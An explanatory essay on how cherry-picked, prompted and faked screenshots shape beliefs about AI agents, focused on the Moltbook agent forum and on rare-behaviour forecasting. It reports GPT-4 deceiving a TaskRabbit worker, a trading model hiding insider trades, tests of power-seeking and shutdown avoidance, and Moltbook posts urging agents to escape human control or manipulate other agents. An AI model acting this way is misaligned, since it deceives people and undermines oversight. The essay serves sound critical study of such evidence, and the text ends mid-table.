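# How selected, prompted and fabricated screenshots shape what people believe about AI agents

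## Agents, runs, transcripts and screenshots

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which takes a series of actions towards a task with little step-by-step direction. A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The tools may be an email account, a web browser or a command line, and the model operates them by writing commands that other software carries out. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) describes agents as systems that "couple language with action". An agent that writes "I have deleted your files" may or may not have deleted them, while a chatbot without tools cannot have done so.

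Few people watch an agent work from beginning to end. Most see only screenshots. Someone who ran an agent posts a few striking lines, others share the image, and occasionally a newspaper writes about it. These images all look the same on a phone. Some give a fair picture of what agents do, others show something that happened once in a great many attempts or that a person told the agent to write, and a few show text that no agent wrote.

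### One run and three lines from it

Take an invented case. Marta has several thousand unread emails. She installs an agent, gives it access to her mailbox and sets it to tidying. Marta is the agent's operator, the word for a person or organisation that sets up an agent, configures it and can instruct it. One attempt by the agent at the task, from start to finish, is a run. The software keeps a log of the run, and Marta's log has seven entries:

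1. A settings file, which Marta wrote when she installed the agent. It tells the model to write in the voice of a weary Victorian butler.
2. Her instruction for the day: archive the newsletters, delete nothing, report at the end.
3. A search of the mailbox for newsletters, with the result: 212 messages.
4. A command to archive all 212, and the mail server's reply that it has moved 140 and will accept no more requests for an hour.
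5. A status message with those numbers.
6. A further instruction from Marta, who asks what the butler really thinks of her inbox and tells it not to hold back.
7. Eleven lines of reply.

Marta posts a screenshot of three of the eleven lines: "I have read every letter in this house. Nobody has written to you out of love since March. I shall tidy no further."

The whole log is the transcript, which records a run's instructions, model output, tool calls and their results. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses the word in much the same sense in its engineering guidance, for the complete record of a trial. Marta's three lines are an excerpt, the part of a transcript that someone shows to others. She forged nothing, since the agent wrote those lines in that order, but a stranger who reads them will still get a false idea of what happened.

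The stranger cannot see the instructions, so they assume the gloomy tone is the agent's own, when it came from a settings file. They also cannot see the earlier turns, including entry 6, where Marta asked for a performance, and entry 4, which shows that the mail server had stopped accepting requests. Without entry 4, the last line reads as a refusal to work. The excerpt also leaves out any other runs. This could have been Marta's third attempt that afternoon, after two that ended with a dull list of numbers she did not think worth posting. Finally, the excerpt doesn't show whether anything happened outside the text. The agent moved 140 newsletters to an archive folder, and 72 stayed where they were. It never opened a personal letter, so the line about love isn't based on anything it did.

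Publishing the full transcript would fix only part of this. It would restore the butler and the second instruction, but the two dull runs have their own transcripts and would stay hidden. For events outside the text, a transcript records only what the tools returned. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment at the end of the trial. A flight-booking agent may end by announcing that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. Finding out what happened to Marta's newsletters requires checking the mailbox.

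### Four questions

These gaps suggest four questions to put to any report of something an agent did, whether the report is a post on X or an article in a newspaper:

1. Did the output exist?
2. Who or what caused it?
3. How often does it happen?
4. Did it have an effect beyond words?

The first question about a screenshot is whether what it shows ever existed, because little else matters if it didn't. A fabricated screenshot is an image of an output that no agent produced, or of a post that never existed. Making one takes almost no skill, since anyone can retype the words on a page in an ordinary web browser before capturing the screen. The useful evidence here is provenance, which shows where an output came from and whether anyone has altered it. A link to the original post provides some provenance, and a log file provides more. Marta's picture is genuine but has no provenance.

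Her three lines are also a prompted output, meaning text that an agent did produce, but because a person or a configuration file steered it there. In her case both did. Prompted outputs show that a model can write a certain kind of thing when told to, which matters if the worry is, say, instructions for a weapon. They are poor evidence of what the model writes when nobody asks. Steering is a matter of degree, because every agent has some instructions, and a settings file that asks for "opinions" steers less than one that supplies a character and a mood.

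Saying how often something happens requires a denominator, the number of runs or outputs that the reported one came from. Marta's denominator is three if the claim is about her agent. If the claim is about mailbox agents in general, and twenty thousand other owners used agents to tidy their mail that day without incident, the denominator is about twenty thousand. A low rate isn't necessarily reassuring, because an agent that wipes a mailbox once in ten thousand runs would wipe a hundred mailboxes a day at a million runs a day.

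How alarming an agent's text is often doesn't match how much harm the agent does. An agent that empties the wrong folder and then writes "All done" has done more damage than Marta's butler, but people are unlikely to screenshot that message.

A correction is any later statement that a report was false, incomplete or misleading, such as a retraction, a fact-check, or one of the Community Notes that users of X attach to posts. A correction may answer one of the four questions without helping to answer the others. If it came out that Marta had asked for the drama, readers would know the cause but have no better idea how often an agent writes such lines unasked.

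### Moltbook

Much of the evidence on how such excerpts arise and spread concerns a single website, Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum where AI agents post, comment and vote in topic communities called submolts while humans read along. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched it on 28 January 2026. According to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*, he bought a new Mac mini, installed an agent on it, named the agent Clawd Clawderberg after the head of Meta, explained the forum he had in mind, and soon had a working prototype. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) is among the papers that date the launch a day earlier, probably because of a single early post. Holtz found one post from 27 January, 44 from the 28th, about 400 from the 29th and about 7,400 from the 30th, when the wider public noticed. Screenshots of agents discussing consciousness and private languages made the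 site famous within days, though several of the most popular turned out to be fake. Meta bought the site in March.

Moltbook developed around OpenClaw, a free agent program by the developer Peter Steinberger, formerly called Clawdbot and Moltbot. OpenClaw runs continuously on its owner's machine and takes messages through ordinary chat apps. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes three main parts: a gateway that manages connections and executes tool calls; "skills", text files that describe particular capabilities; and a "heartbeat", a scheduler that periodically wakes the agent to work through a list of chores. The owner shapes the agent with more text files, such as SOUL.md for its personality. According to *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026), these files are stored on the private machine where the agent runs,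 and nobody can read them from Moltbook. A Moltbook post is therefore already an excerpt before anyone takes a screenshot of it, because visitors see what an account published but not the settings behind it.

*Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (Willison, 2026), published two days after the launch, describes how a human registers an agent. The owner sends the agent a link to skill.md, a file on Moltbook's server, and asks the agent to follow it. The agent installs the skill, creates an account and passes back a claim link, and the owner then posts on X to prove that the agent is theirs. Creating the account takes one call to the site's interface, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found that this call requires no authentication. Because owners prove ownership only afterwards, accounts can pile up without ever being claimed.

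The skill also tells the agent to add Moltbook to its heartbeat. At launch, the agent was to download a second file, heartbeat.md, from Moltbook's server at intervals of four hours or more and follow its instructions. This worried Willison because whoever controlled the site would control the instructions. On 5 February Moltbook shortened the interval to 30 minutes, or 48 wake-ups a day. Each time, the agent reads the feed, may comment or post, and then stops.

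This is why "Who or what caused it?" has no simple answer on Moltbook. An agent can post while its owner sleeps and still be following a checklist that the site's developers wrote. Zerhoudi and colleagues tried to measure how much the checklist matters by comparing archived versions of the instruction files with the volume of posts. Around 1 March, the developers rewrote heartbeat.md to tell agents not to post just because time had passed. Posts fell from about 33,900 a day to about 17,600. The comparison has no control group and only four days of data after the change, and other things on the site were changing at the same time, but a drop of that size is hard to attribute to chance. The same team found that 63% of all posts were in a community named "general", the only one used in the instruction files' code examples. Most of those posts were automated cryptocurrency spam, so the code examples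 were at most half of the explanation.

The wake-up cycle also increases the number of runs. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers put their own agents on Moltbook, woke them every 20 minutes and logged about 400 sessions per agent in a week. An ordinary owner's agent on the 30-minute schedule would run 336 sessions in the same period. Anyone who picks out one odd post from such an agent is choosing from hundreds of sessions, and only the operator has the logs.

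Posts reach the site through a public API, an interface by which one program sends requests to another. Each request contains the account's key, a title, some text and the name of a community, but nothing about how the text was produced. An agent may have composed it unprompted, an owner may have dictated it, or a person may have typed it and sent it with a one-line command. Researchers at the security firm Wiz examined the site that first weekend, and the firm's *Hacking Moltbook* reported that the platform could not check whether an "agent" was an AI or a human with a script. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, which draws on more than two million posts, reports the same limitation in its own data. In late February Moltbook began requiring accounts to solve a garbled arithmetic puzzle, easy for a language model and slow for a person, before a new post became visible. The puzzle keeps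 out someone typing by hand but does little against someone who has a program pass the puzzle to a language model and then post whatever text they like.

A worse problem in Moltbook's first few days was that any visitor could change its posts. Schlicht had announced on X that AI wrote all of the site's code, and Wiz found a key in that code that let anyone read and change the entire database. The researchers altered a live post to prove it. Moltbook blocked write access shortly after midnight GMT on 1 February. A post from before then, including those in the first batch of famous screenshots, may be at its proper address and under the right account name but contain words that neither the agent nor its owner wrote.

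Wiz also found in the database that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents Moltbook was claiming by then, an average of 88 each. Nothing limited the rate of registration. *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Gal Nagli, one of the researchers, said he could have registered a million agents in minutes. The site's own counter kept rising, to more than 1.6 million by 5 February (Fortune, 2026).

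Counts of active accounts are far lower. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, found about 185,000 active agents behind more than four million posts. The Brazilian magazine Exame took the newest registration figures from the site on 1 October and published them in *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026).

| Date | What the figure counts | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
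| 30 January 2026 | Agents on the homepage counter | 32,912 | Willison |
| 27 to 31 January | Accounts with at least one post or comment | 6,159 | Holtz |
| About 1 February | Agents the site claimed | 1.5 million | Wiz |
| About 1 February | Human owners in the database | about 17,000 | Wiz |
| 27 January to 9 March | Accounts that had posted | 120,811 | Zerhoudi and colleagues |
| 1 October | Agents the site claimed | 2.92 million | Exame |
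| 1 October | Agents with a verified human owner | 214,000 | Exame |

Wiz concluded from its figures that Moltbook was "largely humans operating fleets of bots", but the average of 88 agents per owner doesn't establish that on its own. A handful of people registering empty accounts by the hundred thousand could raise the average just as much as 17,000 people with a fleet each. The ratio does rule out 1.5 million separate assistants, each with its own owner, gathering to talk. Holtz's count is also evidence against that picture, because fewer than one in five of the agents the homepage had counted the day before had written anything by the morning of 31 January. Activity has since become even more concentrated, with ten accounts writing 52% of the posts in Exame's sample from June to September.

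Working out how rare a strange post is would require the number of sessions in which agents woke, read the feed and wrote something ordinary or nothing. None of these numbers provides that count, and the records of those sessions are scattered across the owners' computers.

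## How a rare output is picked from many runs

Without those records, a reader can still assume a rate for strange posts and calculate how many a site of Moltbook's size would produce. Even a very low rate would yield something worth a screenshot.

### The chance of at least one

Let p be the probability that a single output is odd in whatever sense matters, for example that it calls for the end of humanity, and let n be the number of outputs. A single output is ordinary with probability 1 − p. If the outputs are independent of one another, their probabilities multiply, so all n are ordinary with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one odd output is whatever remains:

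P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is almost exactly −p, which makes (1 − p)^n almost exactly e^(−np). This gives a simpler form:

P ≈ 1 − e^(−np)

Here the chance depends only on np, the expected number of odd outputs, so halving the rate p and doubling the number of runs n leaves it unchanged.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, analysed 226,938 Moltbook posts from a period of fourteen days. With that n, the formula gives:

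| Assumed rate of odd posts | Odd posts to expect | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 23 | practically certain |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.3 | 90% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.23 | 20% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.023 | 2% |

A rare output becomes more likely to appear as posts accumulate. By the time De Marzo, Marin and Garcia counted more than four million posts, an output with a one-in-a-million chance per post had about a 98% chance of having appeared at least once.

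The formula treats every post as an independent draw with the same p, but real posts are not independent and their probabilities differ. Unequal probabilities matter little, because the sum of the individual probabilities can replace np. Dependence matters more, because a single account with a strange settings file may write the same strange thing many times. Dube, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*, found that 1% of agents produced 76% of all posts and comments in their data. If odd posts come in batches of ten, the 2.3 expected posts amount to 0.23 expected batches, and the chance of seeing any falls from 90% to 20%. A batch that does appear contains ten examples, which look like a trend.

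The same formula also works when nothing odd has happened yet. Suppose a developer runs an agent n times and it never deletes the wrong mailbox. The highest plausible rate of wrong deletions is the p that gives such a clean record a 5% chance, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 clean runs, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 at the same confidence level takes about 30,000 clean runs. The shortcut fails for very small n. Marta had only three clean runs, for which the exact equation gives 63%, so she learned almost nothing about what her agent would never do.

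### What a picked excerpt is evidence for

Suppose Ana thinks one Moltbook post in 100 is hostile to humans, and Ben thinks one in 100,000 is. An onlooker gives each an even chance of being right. Under Bayes' rule, the onlooker updates on new evidence by multiplying the odds that Ana is right by the probability of that evidence if she is right, then dividing by its probability if Ben is right.

If the onlooker opens one post at random and finds it hostile, that result was a thousand times more probable if Ana is right, so the odds move from even to 1,000 to 1 in her favour. Suppose instead that a stranger goes through all 226,938 posts looking for the most alarming one and shares a screenshot of it. The stranger was certain to find a hostile post if Ana is right, and still had a 90% chance of finding one if Ben is right. The ratio is only 1 to 0.9, so the onlooker's confidence in Ana should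 rise from 50% to about 53%, even if the screenshot shows exactly the same words as the randomly opened post.

The onlooker usually won't know how the stranger chose the post, but this makes less difference than one might expect. If there is a 10% chance that the stranger shared a post at random and a 90% chance that they searched for the worst one, the onlooker's confidence in Ana still rises only to about 53%. Even if Ana is right, a random post would hardly ever be hostile, so a hostile post is a strong sign that the stranger went looking for it.

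A genuine screenshot shows that at least one account on Moltbook has posted such text, so the rate is not zero. If the true rate were below about one in 4.4 million, a search through 226,938 posts would find a hostile one less than 5% of the time. Any higher rate, up to and including 100%, is compatible with the screenshot. A picked excerpt therefore gives only a rough lower limit on the rate. A clean test record gives only an upper limit, which is usually what people arguing about a screenshot disagree about.

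### Attempts that nobody posts

Selection often starts with a single owner. An agent on Moltbook's schedule wakes 336 times a week. If one session in 100 produces something quotable, the owner has a 97% chance of getting at least one such session that week, and can post only that one. More generally, the best of k attempts beats, on average, a fraction k/(k + 1) of what the agent is likely to write, and a reader can't tell from the screenshot what k was. That fraction is 75% for three attempts, 95% for twenty and 99.7% for 336.

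Asking owners how often they tried would help less than it seems to, because a rare output can emerge from many owners who each tried once. Suppose 17,000 owners, roughly the number Wiz found in Moltbook's database, each ask their agent one question about humanity, and one answer in a thousand is chilling. About seventeen owners get a chilling answer and can truthfully post that they asked only once. The other 16,983 have no reason to post anything, so all the resulting posts are chilling even though nobody misleads anyone on purpose.

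Later choices multiply the effect. Other agents vote on a post, X users decide whether to share it, and a journalist decides whether to quote it. If striking posts are ten times as likely as dull ones to pass each of these three steps, they are a thousand times as likely to pass all three. If one in a thousand posts on the site were striking, about half of the posts that passed all three steps would be. Collections of transcripts that users have posted are shaped by the same kinds of choices, and counting the transcripts carefully doesn't correct for that.

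### From a small test to a large deployment

A developer who wants to know how an agent will behave over millions of runs can rarely run millions of tests. The rule of three gives only a loose limit on the failure rate. After a thousand tests without a failure, the rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which would mean 300 failures in 100,000 runs. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, learn more from tests without failures by measuring how close each query came to failing.

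Their central quantity is the elicitation probability, the probability that a particular query produces a given behaviour on any one try. If a model refuses a query 999 times in 1,000 and answers it once, the query's elicitation probability is about 0.001, and a test that tries it once would almost certainly record it as safe. If n queries have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ and each is tried once, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), the general form of the formula above.

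Most of that risk usually comes from a few very bad queries, and the worst query gets worse as the set of queries grows. Jones and colleagues convert each query's elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and rank the queries by it. They found that the highest scores rise in nearly a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit a line through the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the size of the deployment.

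Suppose, as an invented example, that the most dangerous query in a hundred has an elicitation probability of 10^−6, and the most dangerous in a thousand has 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a factor of 1.5, from 6 to 4. If the scores follow a straight line, the exponent shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in queries. At 10,000 queries it is about 2.7, or one success in 465 tries, and at 100,000 it is about 1.8, or one in 60. A test that ran each of a thousand queries once would very probably have found nothing, but a deployment with 100,000 queries would contain one that succeeds about once in 60 tries.

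To check the method, the team had a model write queries that tried to extract instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used as few as 100 queries to forecast the worst query in sets of up to 90,000. Across all settings, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. This rose to 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but it is much narrower than a range from zero to 0.3%.

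They also ran a test closer to agent behavior. They generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that turn a general model into, say, a sales or medical assistant, and gave the model multiple-choice questions in which one option meant gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts for the worst system prompt were off by an average of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. This result is harder to apply to agents because, as the paper acknowledges, picking an answer on a questionnaire may not predict what a model does with a command line.

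The method assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. That assumption fails when people adapt their attacks to the model or find new uses for it, as happened with Moltbook. A developer who had tested OpenClaw on emails and calendars would have had no test queries from a forum where thousands of other agents were already writing about consciousness. Jones and colleagues tested the straight-line forecast only up to three orders of magnitude beyond the size of the test, so using it past that range is also an assumption. And because the line is fitted to only ten points, one unusual test query can shift the forecast noticeably.

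Someone who sees only a screenshot can't calculate how often the output occurs, because that requires running the same query on the same model many times. On Moltbook, the query includes a settings file on the owner's machine. The owner could rerun the query a hundred times and report how often the output appeared, but few owners have any reason to.

### What Moltbook contained

Researchers who downloaded Moltbook in bulk could check how common its famous themes were, including consciousness, private languages, new religions and hostility to humans.

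Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, searched 137,485 posts from the first nine days for keywords. They counted 13,644 pro-human posts (9.92%) and 646 anti-human ones (0.47%), a ratio of 21 to 1. They describe the anti-human posts as marginal and often satirical. Keywords are a crude measure of attitude, and about nine in ten posts fell into neither group. The site's instructions may also have raised the pro-human count, because they suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with that day. Even with a large error in the count, hostile posts would still be a small minority.

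Li's search gives almost the same figure, 0.43% of posts, for the days before a security breach took the site offline for about 44 hours at the start of February. The two data sets overlap, so this is mostly a check that the result doesn't hang on one team's choice of keywords. Li also has figures for the period after the restart:

| Theme in Li's data | Before the shutdown | After the restart |
|---|---|---|
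| "My human" and similar phrases | 17.2% | 4.4% |
| Consciousness | 10.2% | 4.0% |
| Secret languages | 0.75% | 0.48% |
| Crustafarianism, a mock religion about lobsters | 0.51% | 0.18% |
| Hostility to humans | 0.43% | 0.06% |

Li, who used the timing of posts to judge which accounts people were steering, takes the sevenfold fall in hostile posts as a sign that those posts had depended on human effort. Growth in advertising cannot explain much of the fall, since promotional posts rose only from 21% to 28% of the total over the same period. The novelty may also have worn off, and some of the accounts that posted the hostile messages may never have come back.

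Selection distorted some of these themes much more than others. Screenshots of agents musing about their own consciousness gave a fair idea of perhaps a tenth of the early site. Dube and colleagues, who classified posts by topic over 23 days, put 10.3% of the substantive ones under philosophy and opinion, behind science and technology (28.0%) and economy and finance (22.8%). Manifestos against humanity made up fewer than one post in 200, but there were 646 of them, enough for someone to share one a day for 21 months without repeating any.

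No study of the site has counted the screenshots, so the size of the distortion in people's feeds is unknown, but it could be large. Pro-human posts outnumber anti-human ones on the site by 21 to 1. If people were a hundred times as likely to share an anti-human post as a pro-human one, anti-human posts would outnumber pro-human ones by nearly 5 to 1 among the posts they shared.

Moltbook's own rankings made the picking easier. According to Zhang and colleagues, the four highest-scoring posts all urged agents to break free of human control or used similar rhetoric, and the top one, titled "NUCLEAR WAR", had 730,718 upvotes. They also report that posts they class as attacks, meaning attempts to manipulate other agents, scored an average of 309, six times the average of 51 for ordinary posts. The data set had only 27,269 agents, so a score of 730,718 cannot come from one vote per agent, and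 the paper describes one post that contained working code to exploit a flaw in the voting system. From the paper's totals, the top four posts alone must account for more than half of all the points that attack posts received. The sixfold difference is therefore poor evidence that agents in general preferred such content, but a visitor who sorted the site by score would still have seen those four posts first.

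In Moltbook's first days, the blogger Scott Alexander openly picked out posts for their interest. Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* introduces its pictures as "my favorite Moltbook posts". He also told readers that the top-ranked post at the time was an account of a routine coding job, followed by a complaint in Chinese about running out of memory. He had his own agent join in and reported that its comments resembled the rest, a small control that at least rules out the idea that people had typed everything. He warned that any particularly interesting post might have started with a human.

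A few days later, in Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook*, Alexander sorted the posts into types and included the tedious ones, such as cryptocurrency promotion, spam and an agent that talked like a pirate. He also checked some stories against outside facts. One agent claimed that it "used to spend weeks" debating software design, and Alexander pointed out that agents of its kind had existed for only a few weeks. Neither article gives the total number of posts he chose from, so readers can't estimate how common any type of post was. Both do explain how he chose the posts, so readers can allow for the selection. That explanation is lost when somebody copies a single image out of the article, and Alexander expected newspapers to quote some of the same posts.

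### The precedent of ape language

Scientists had trouble with striking excerpts long before AI agents existed. In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner began teaching American Sign Language to Washoe, a young chimpanzee who learned 132 signs. When she first saw a swan she signed "water bird", and the phrase became famous as evidence that an ape could combine words to create a new meaning. Koko, a gorilla in Francine Patterson's care, learned more than a thousand signs, and Patterson announced in 1978 that language was no longer unique to humans.

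*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, retells this history as a warning to AI researchers. The apes signed all day, and keepers who were fond of them wrote down the feats that impressed them most. Nobody worked out how often an apt pair of signs would turn up by chance. In the terms used above, "water bird" came from a large, unrecorded n. The ape could also have been naming the water and the bird separately.

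The psychologist Herb Terrace at Columbia University at first believed that chimpanzees could learn language. He set out to record every exchange between his chimpanzee, Nim, and the trainers, and then analysed the complete set. The recordings showed that the trainers were unwittingly cueing Nim's signs and that Nim's long strings had no grammar. One 16-sign plea for an orange mostly repeated "give", "me" and "eat". Terrace published the negative result in 1979, and funding for the field collapsed. His examples were no better than the Gardners', but he also had the full set of exchanges they came from and a record of what the trainers were doing at the time.

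Summerfield and colleagues see the same habits in research on scheming, the covert pursuit by an AI system of goals its makers did not intend. One of their examples comes from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, in which the model got a worker on the TaskRabbit website to solve a CAPTCHA by pretending to have a vision impairment. Retellings often leave out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. The prompts and transcript are not public. In another study, a model in the role of a stock trader acted on an insider tip and then hid this from its manager. The study did "not aim to draw conclusions about the likelihood" of such behaviour, and treated the case as proof that it can happen. Summerfield and colleagues complain that other writers then cite such results as firmer evidence than that.

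Anecdotes are harder to excuse in AI research than in ape-language research, because AI researchers can repeat the test. The chimpanzee Washoe could see her first swan only once, but a researcher can give the same model the same prompt a thousand times, with no memory carried over, and count how often the striking output appears. Summerfield and colleagues recommend publishing that kind of count beside every striking example, along with the conditions that produced it. They accept that many papers on scheming already report percentages. Their criticism covers work published up to mid-2025, and they say they do not consider scheming impossible, or even unlikely, in future models.

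The paper also responds to likely objections from the field, including that anecdotes are a sensible tool for people who worry about the worst case. It gives the example of a tennis player who wrongly calls a ball out. One bad call could be cheating or a mistake, and only a repeated pattern would show which. That is right about tendencies, but it does not fully answer the objection. Much safety testing is red-teaming, in which people attack a system on purpose to find its failures, and the claim being tested is often universal, such as that a model never helps with a certain weapon. One genuine counterexample refutes such a claim, however rare the failure is. The mistake is to then treat the counterexample as evidence that models usually behave this way, or that they do so without pressure.

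Another objection is that the stakes are so high that researchers should accept weak evidence now, while there is still time to act. Summerfield and colleagues reply that importance should not change how one weighs evidence, and that work which later proves unreliable will damage the whole field. The two positions are closer than they seem, because a government can sensibly spend money on a danger it considers 5% likely without persuading itself that the likelihood is 50%, and it will spend the money better if it has an accurate estimate.

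They concede that the field moves quickly. AI models, unlike apes, change every few months, so a study that waits for every control condition may appear after its model has gone out of use. They accept that early, rougher reports are sometimes justified, but think the field had come to favour speed too much. Reporting the number of attempts is among the easiest of their requests to meet, since a researcher who has rerun a prompt forty times to get a good example already knows the number.

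## Prompted outputs presented as spontaneous behaviour

A count of attempts helps little if somebody asked for the output, since a model may write a threat in forty out of forty attempts if a researcher tells it to. Readers also need to know what people contributed to the output. On Moltbook, people could contribute in several ways, most of which leave no trace in the post.

### Ways to steer an agent

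The simplest way to produce a seemingly spontaneous post is to tell the agent what to write. On the weekend after Moltbook's launch, the X user @KookCapitalLLC published screenshots that showed them directing their own bot to post a plan to "overthrow humanity". They added that everything on the site was fake, according to The Daily Dot's *Is Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, actually real?*. The demonstration proved that such a post can come from an instruction, but not that all the others did. Likewise, one unprompted manifesto would not prove that agents in general want to overthrow anyone.

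Some instructions are much less specific. An agent called S1nth wrote that its owner had told it to go and post something while he scrolled on his phone. If that is true, the agent chose the words itself, although the owner decided when it would post.

A persona file is harder to notice than a direct instruction, because the agent loads it in every session without anyone asking. Owners who never write one may still be using the default text that comes with OpenClaw. In *Autoreflection*, a philosopher's study of Moltbook's first twelve days, Lewis (2026) quotes the opening of the standard SOUL.md as it stood in July: "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." An agent that wonders in public who it is may be following that line. Lewis suspects that the contemplative tone of many early posts came from OpenClaw's files, since people's philosophical discussions online tend to be argumentative.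 Comparing agents with and without the template would test this.

One owner's settings can also influence other people's agents. AI-Noon assists a Muslim household in Singapore, and its settings include prayer reminders and Sufi teachings. Astral Codex Ten noted that it had taken on the personality of a Muslim jurist. On 29 January AI-Noon explained *isnad*, the chain of narrators by which Islamic scholars authenticate a saying of the Prophet. Another agent, eudaemon_0, adopted the idea and popularised it as a way to vet software and memories. By 8 February other agents had used the word in 4,618 posts and comments, and Lewis found that 69% of these named neither AI-Noon nor eudaemon_0. Anyone who saw a screenshot of one of those could easily have thought that agents had invented the tradition.

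Agents also pick up things that nobody meant as an instruction. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, compared the posts of 10,659 agents with their owners' posts on X, using 43 measures of topic, values, emotion and style. Agents resembled their own owners more than randomly chosen users, even when the agent had no public bio. They attribute this to agents absorbing their owners' habits through everyday use, from long conversations and from files on the owner's computer. An agent with no public bio may still have a filled-in private persona file, so deliberate settings may account for more of the resemblance than this comparison suggests.

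Moltbook's developers also supplied topics, suggesting in skill.md that agents "share something you helped your human with today", ask for advice on a tricky problem, or start a discussion about "AI/agent life". Lewis, who read a later version of the file, mentions only the first two and writes that the site did not specifically encourage reflection, so the developers may have dropped the third. Li found phrases matching the three suggestions in 5,585 posts, 2.46% of the total, and more than half of these posts were about life as an agent. The matching posts averaged 38 upvotes, against fewer than 8 for other posts, so visitors would have seen them more often than their number implies.

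It is unclear how many of those posts the suggestions caused. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that agents mostly ignored loose advice, such as to upvote good posts, until the developers added it to the checklist that agents run each time they wake up. Hard limits worked immediately, and the average number of first-day actions fell from 33 to 4 when the developers capped what new accounts could do on their first day.

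A person can also post without using a model. Luo and colleagues report that, according to the platform's documentation, people cannot write posts directly. In practice, the site accepts any text sent with an account's key. The sender is usually the owner, but for a while it could have been a stranger, because the security breach exposed about 1.5 million keys. A screenshot of such a post accurately shows the site, even though no AI wrote the text.

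Claims to have faked spontaneous AI behaviour also need checking. Complex's *Moltbook, a Social Network Platform for AI, Reportedly Had Humans Influencing It* repeats Peter Girnus's claim that he took 20 minutes to write a manifesto that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had shared. Complex did not confirm the claim, and a confession on X can attract as much attention as the original post.

People set up the accounts on Moltbook, but an agent on a schedule can write a post that its owner neither asked for nor reads. An industry source quoted in *MIT Technology Review* therefore went too far in saying that "nothing happens without explicit human direction" there. Schneier on Security's *On Moltbook* (2026) reproduced the passage. It is more useful to ask which parts of a post a person supplied, and the answer depends on how the post was produced.

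| Route | What a person supplies | Effect on posting times |
|---|---|---|
| Direct instruction | The moment, and often the subject or the exact words | Usually interrupts the schedule |
| Persona file | Voice and interests, in every session | None |
| Topics suggested by the site | Subjects, for all agents at once | None |
| Text sent with the account's key | Every word | Uneven if someone types it, even if a program sends it on a timer |

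### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

In the TaskRabbit episode that Summerfield and colleagues discuss, GPT-4 lied to a worker to get past a CAPTCHA, but a researcher suggested the site and did the browsing. If a retelling leaves out the researcher, it sounds as if GPT-4 thought of hiring a human, found one and carried out the plan by itself. The episode is weak evidence that GPT-4 could have done any of that alone.

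Although the researcher helped with the website, the model still lied to a person to get a task done. But without the unpublished prompts, readers cannot tell how far the instructions pushed the model towards deception.

### Li's timing test

For most Moltbook posts, there isn't even a partial record of what people supplied. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li tried to infer this from when accounts posted.

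The method relies on the four-hour wake-up cycle that agents followed in Moltbook's first days. An agent left alone should post at fairly even intervals, but its owner can prompt it to post at any time, which makes the intervals uneven.

Li measures how unevenly an account posts using the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their mean. An agent with gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours has a mean gap of 4 hours and a standard deviation of 0.71 hours, so its coefficient is 0.18. A second agent, with gaps of half an hour, half an hour, one hour and 14 hours, has the same mean gap, but its standard deviation is 5.8 hours and its coefficient is 1.44.

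Li classifies accounts below 0.5 as autonomous, those above 1.0 as human-influenced, and those in between as ambiguous. The calculation excludes comments, because agents may reply to others at any time, and requires at least five posts per account. Of 55,932 accounts, 9,838 had that many, and Li classified 15.3% of these as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as ambiguous. Press reports and later papers can easily mistake these for shares of the whole site. Of all the accounts in the data, 2.7% were classified as autonomous and 9.6% as human-influenced, while 82% had too few posts to classify.

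To check that the category names were accurate, Li used Moltbook's shutdown at the start of February, which lasted 44 hours according to the paper. Moltbook had cancelled every agent's login, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand when it restarted. Li reports that 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, and takes this to confirm that people were actively running the irregular accounts.

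Li then traced the origins of six themes that had made the site famous. For each one, Li found the earliest post or comment containing any of a list of keywords and looked up the timing coefficient of the account behind it. Li called a theme human-seeded if that coefficient was above 1.0, or if the theme's share of posts fell by more than half after the restart. Li put themes that matched the site's own suggestions in a separate category.

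| Theme | Timing of the first account | Fall in share after the restart | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human-seeded |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Human-seeded |
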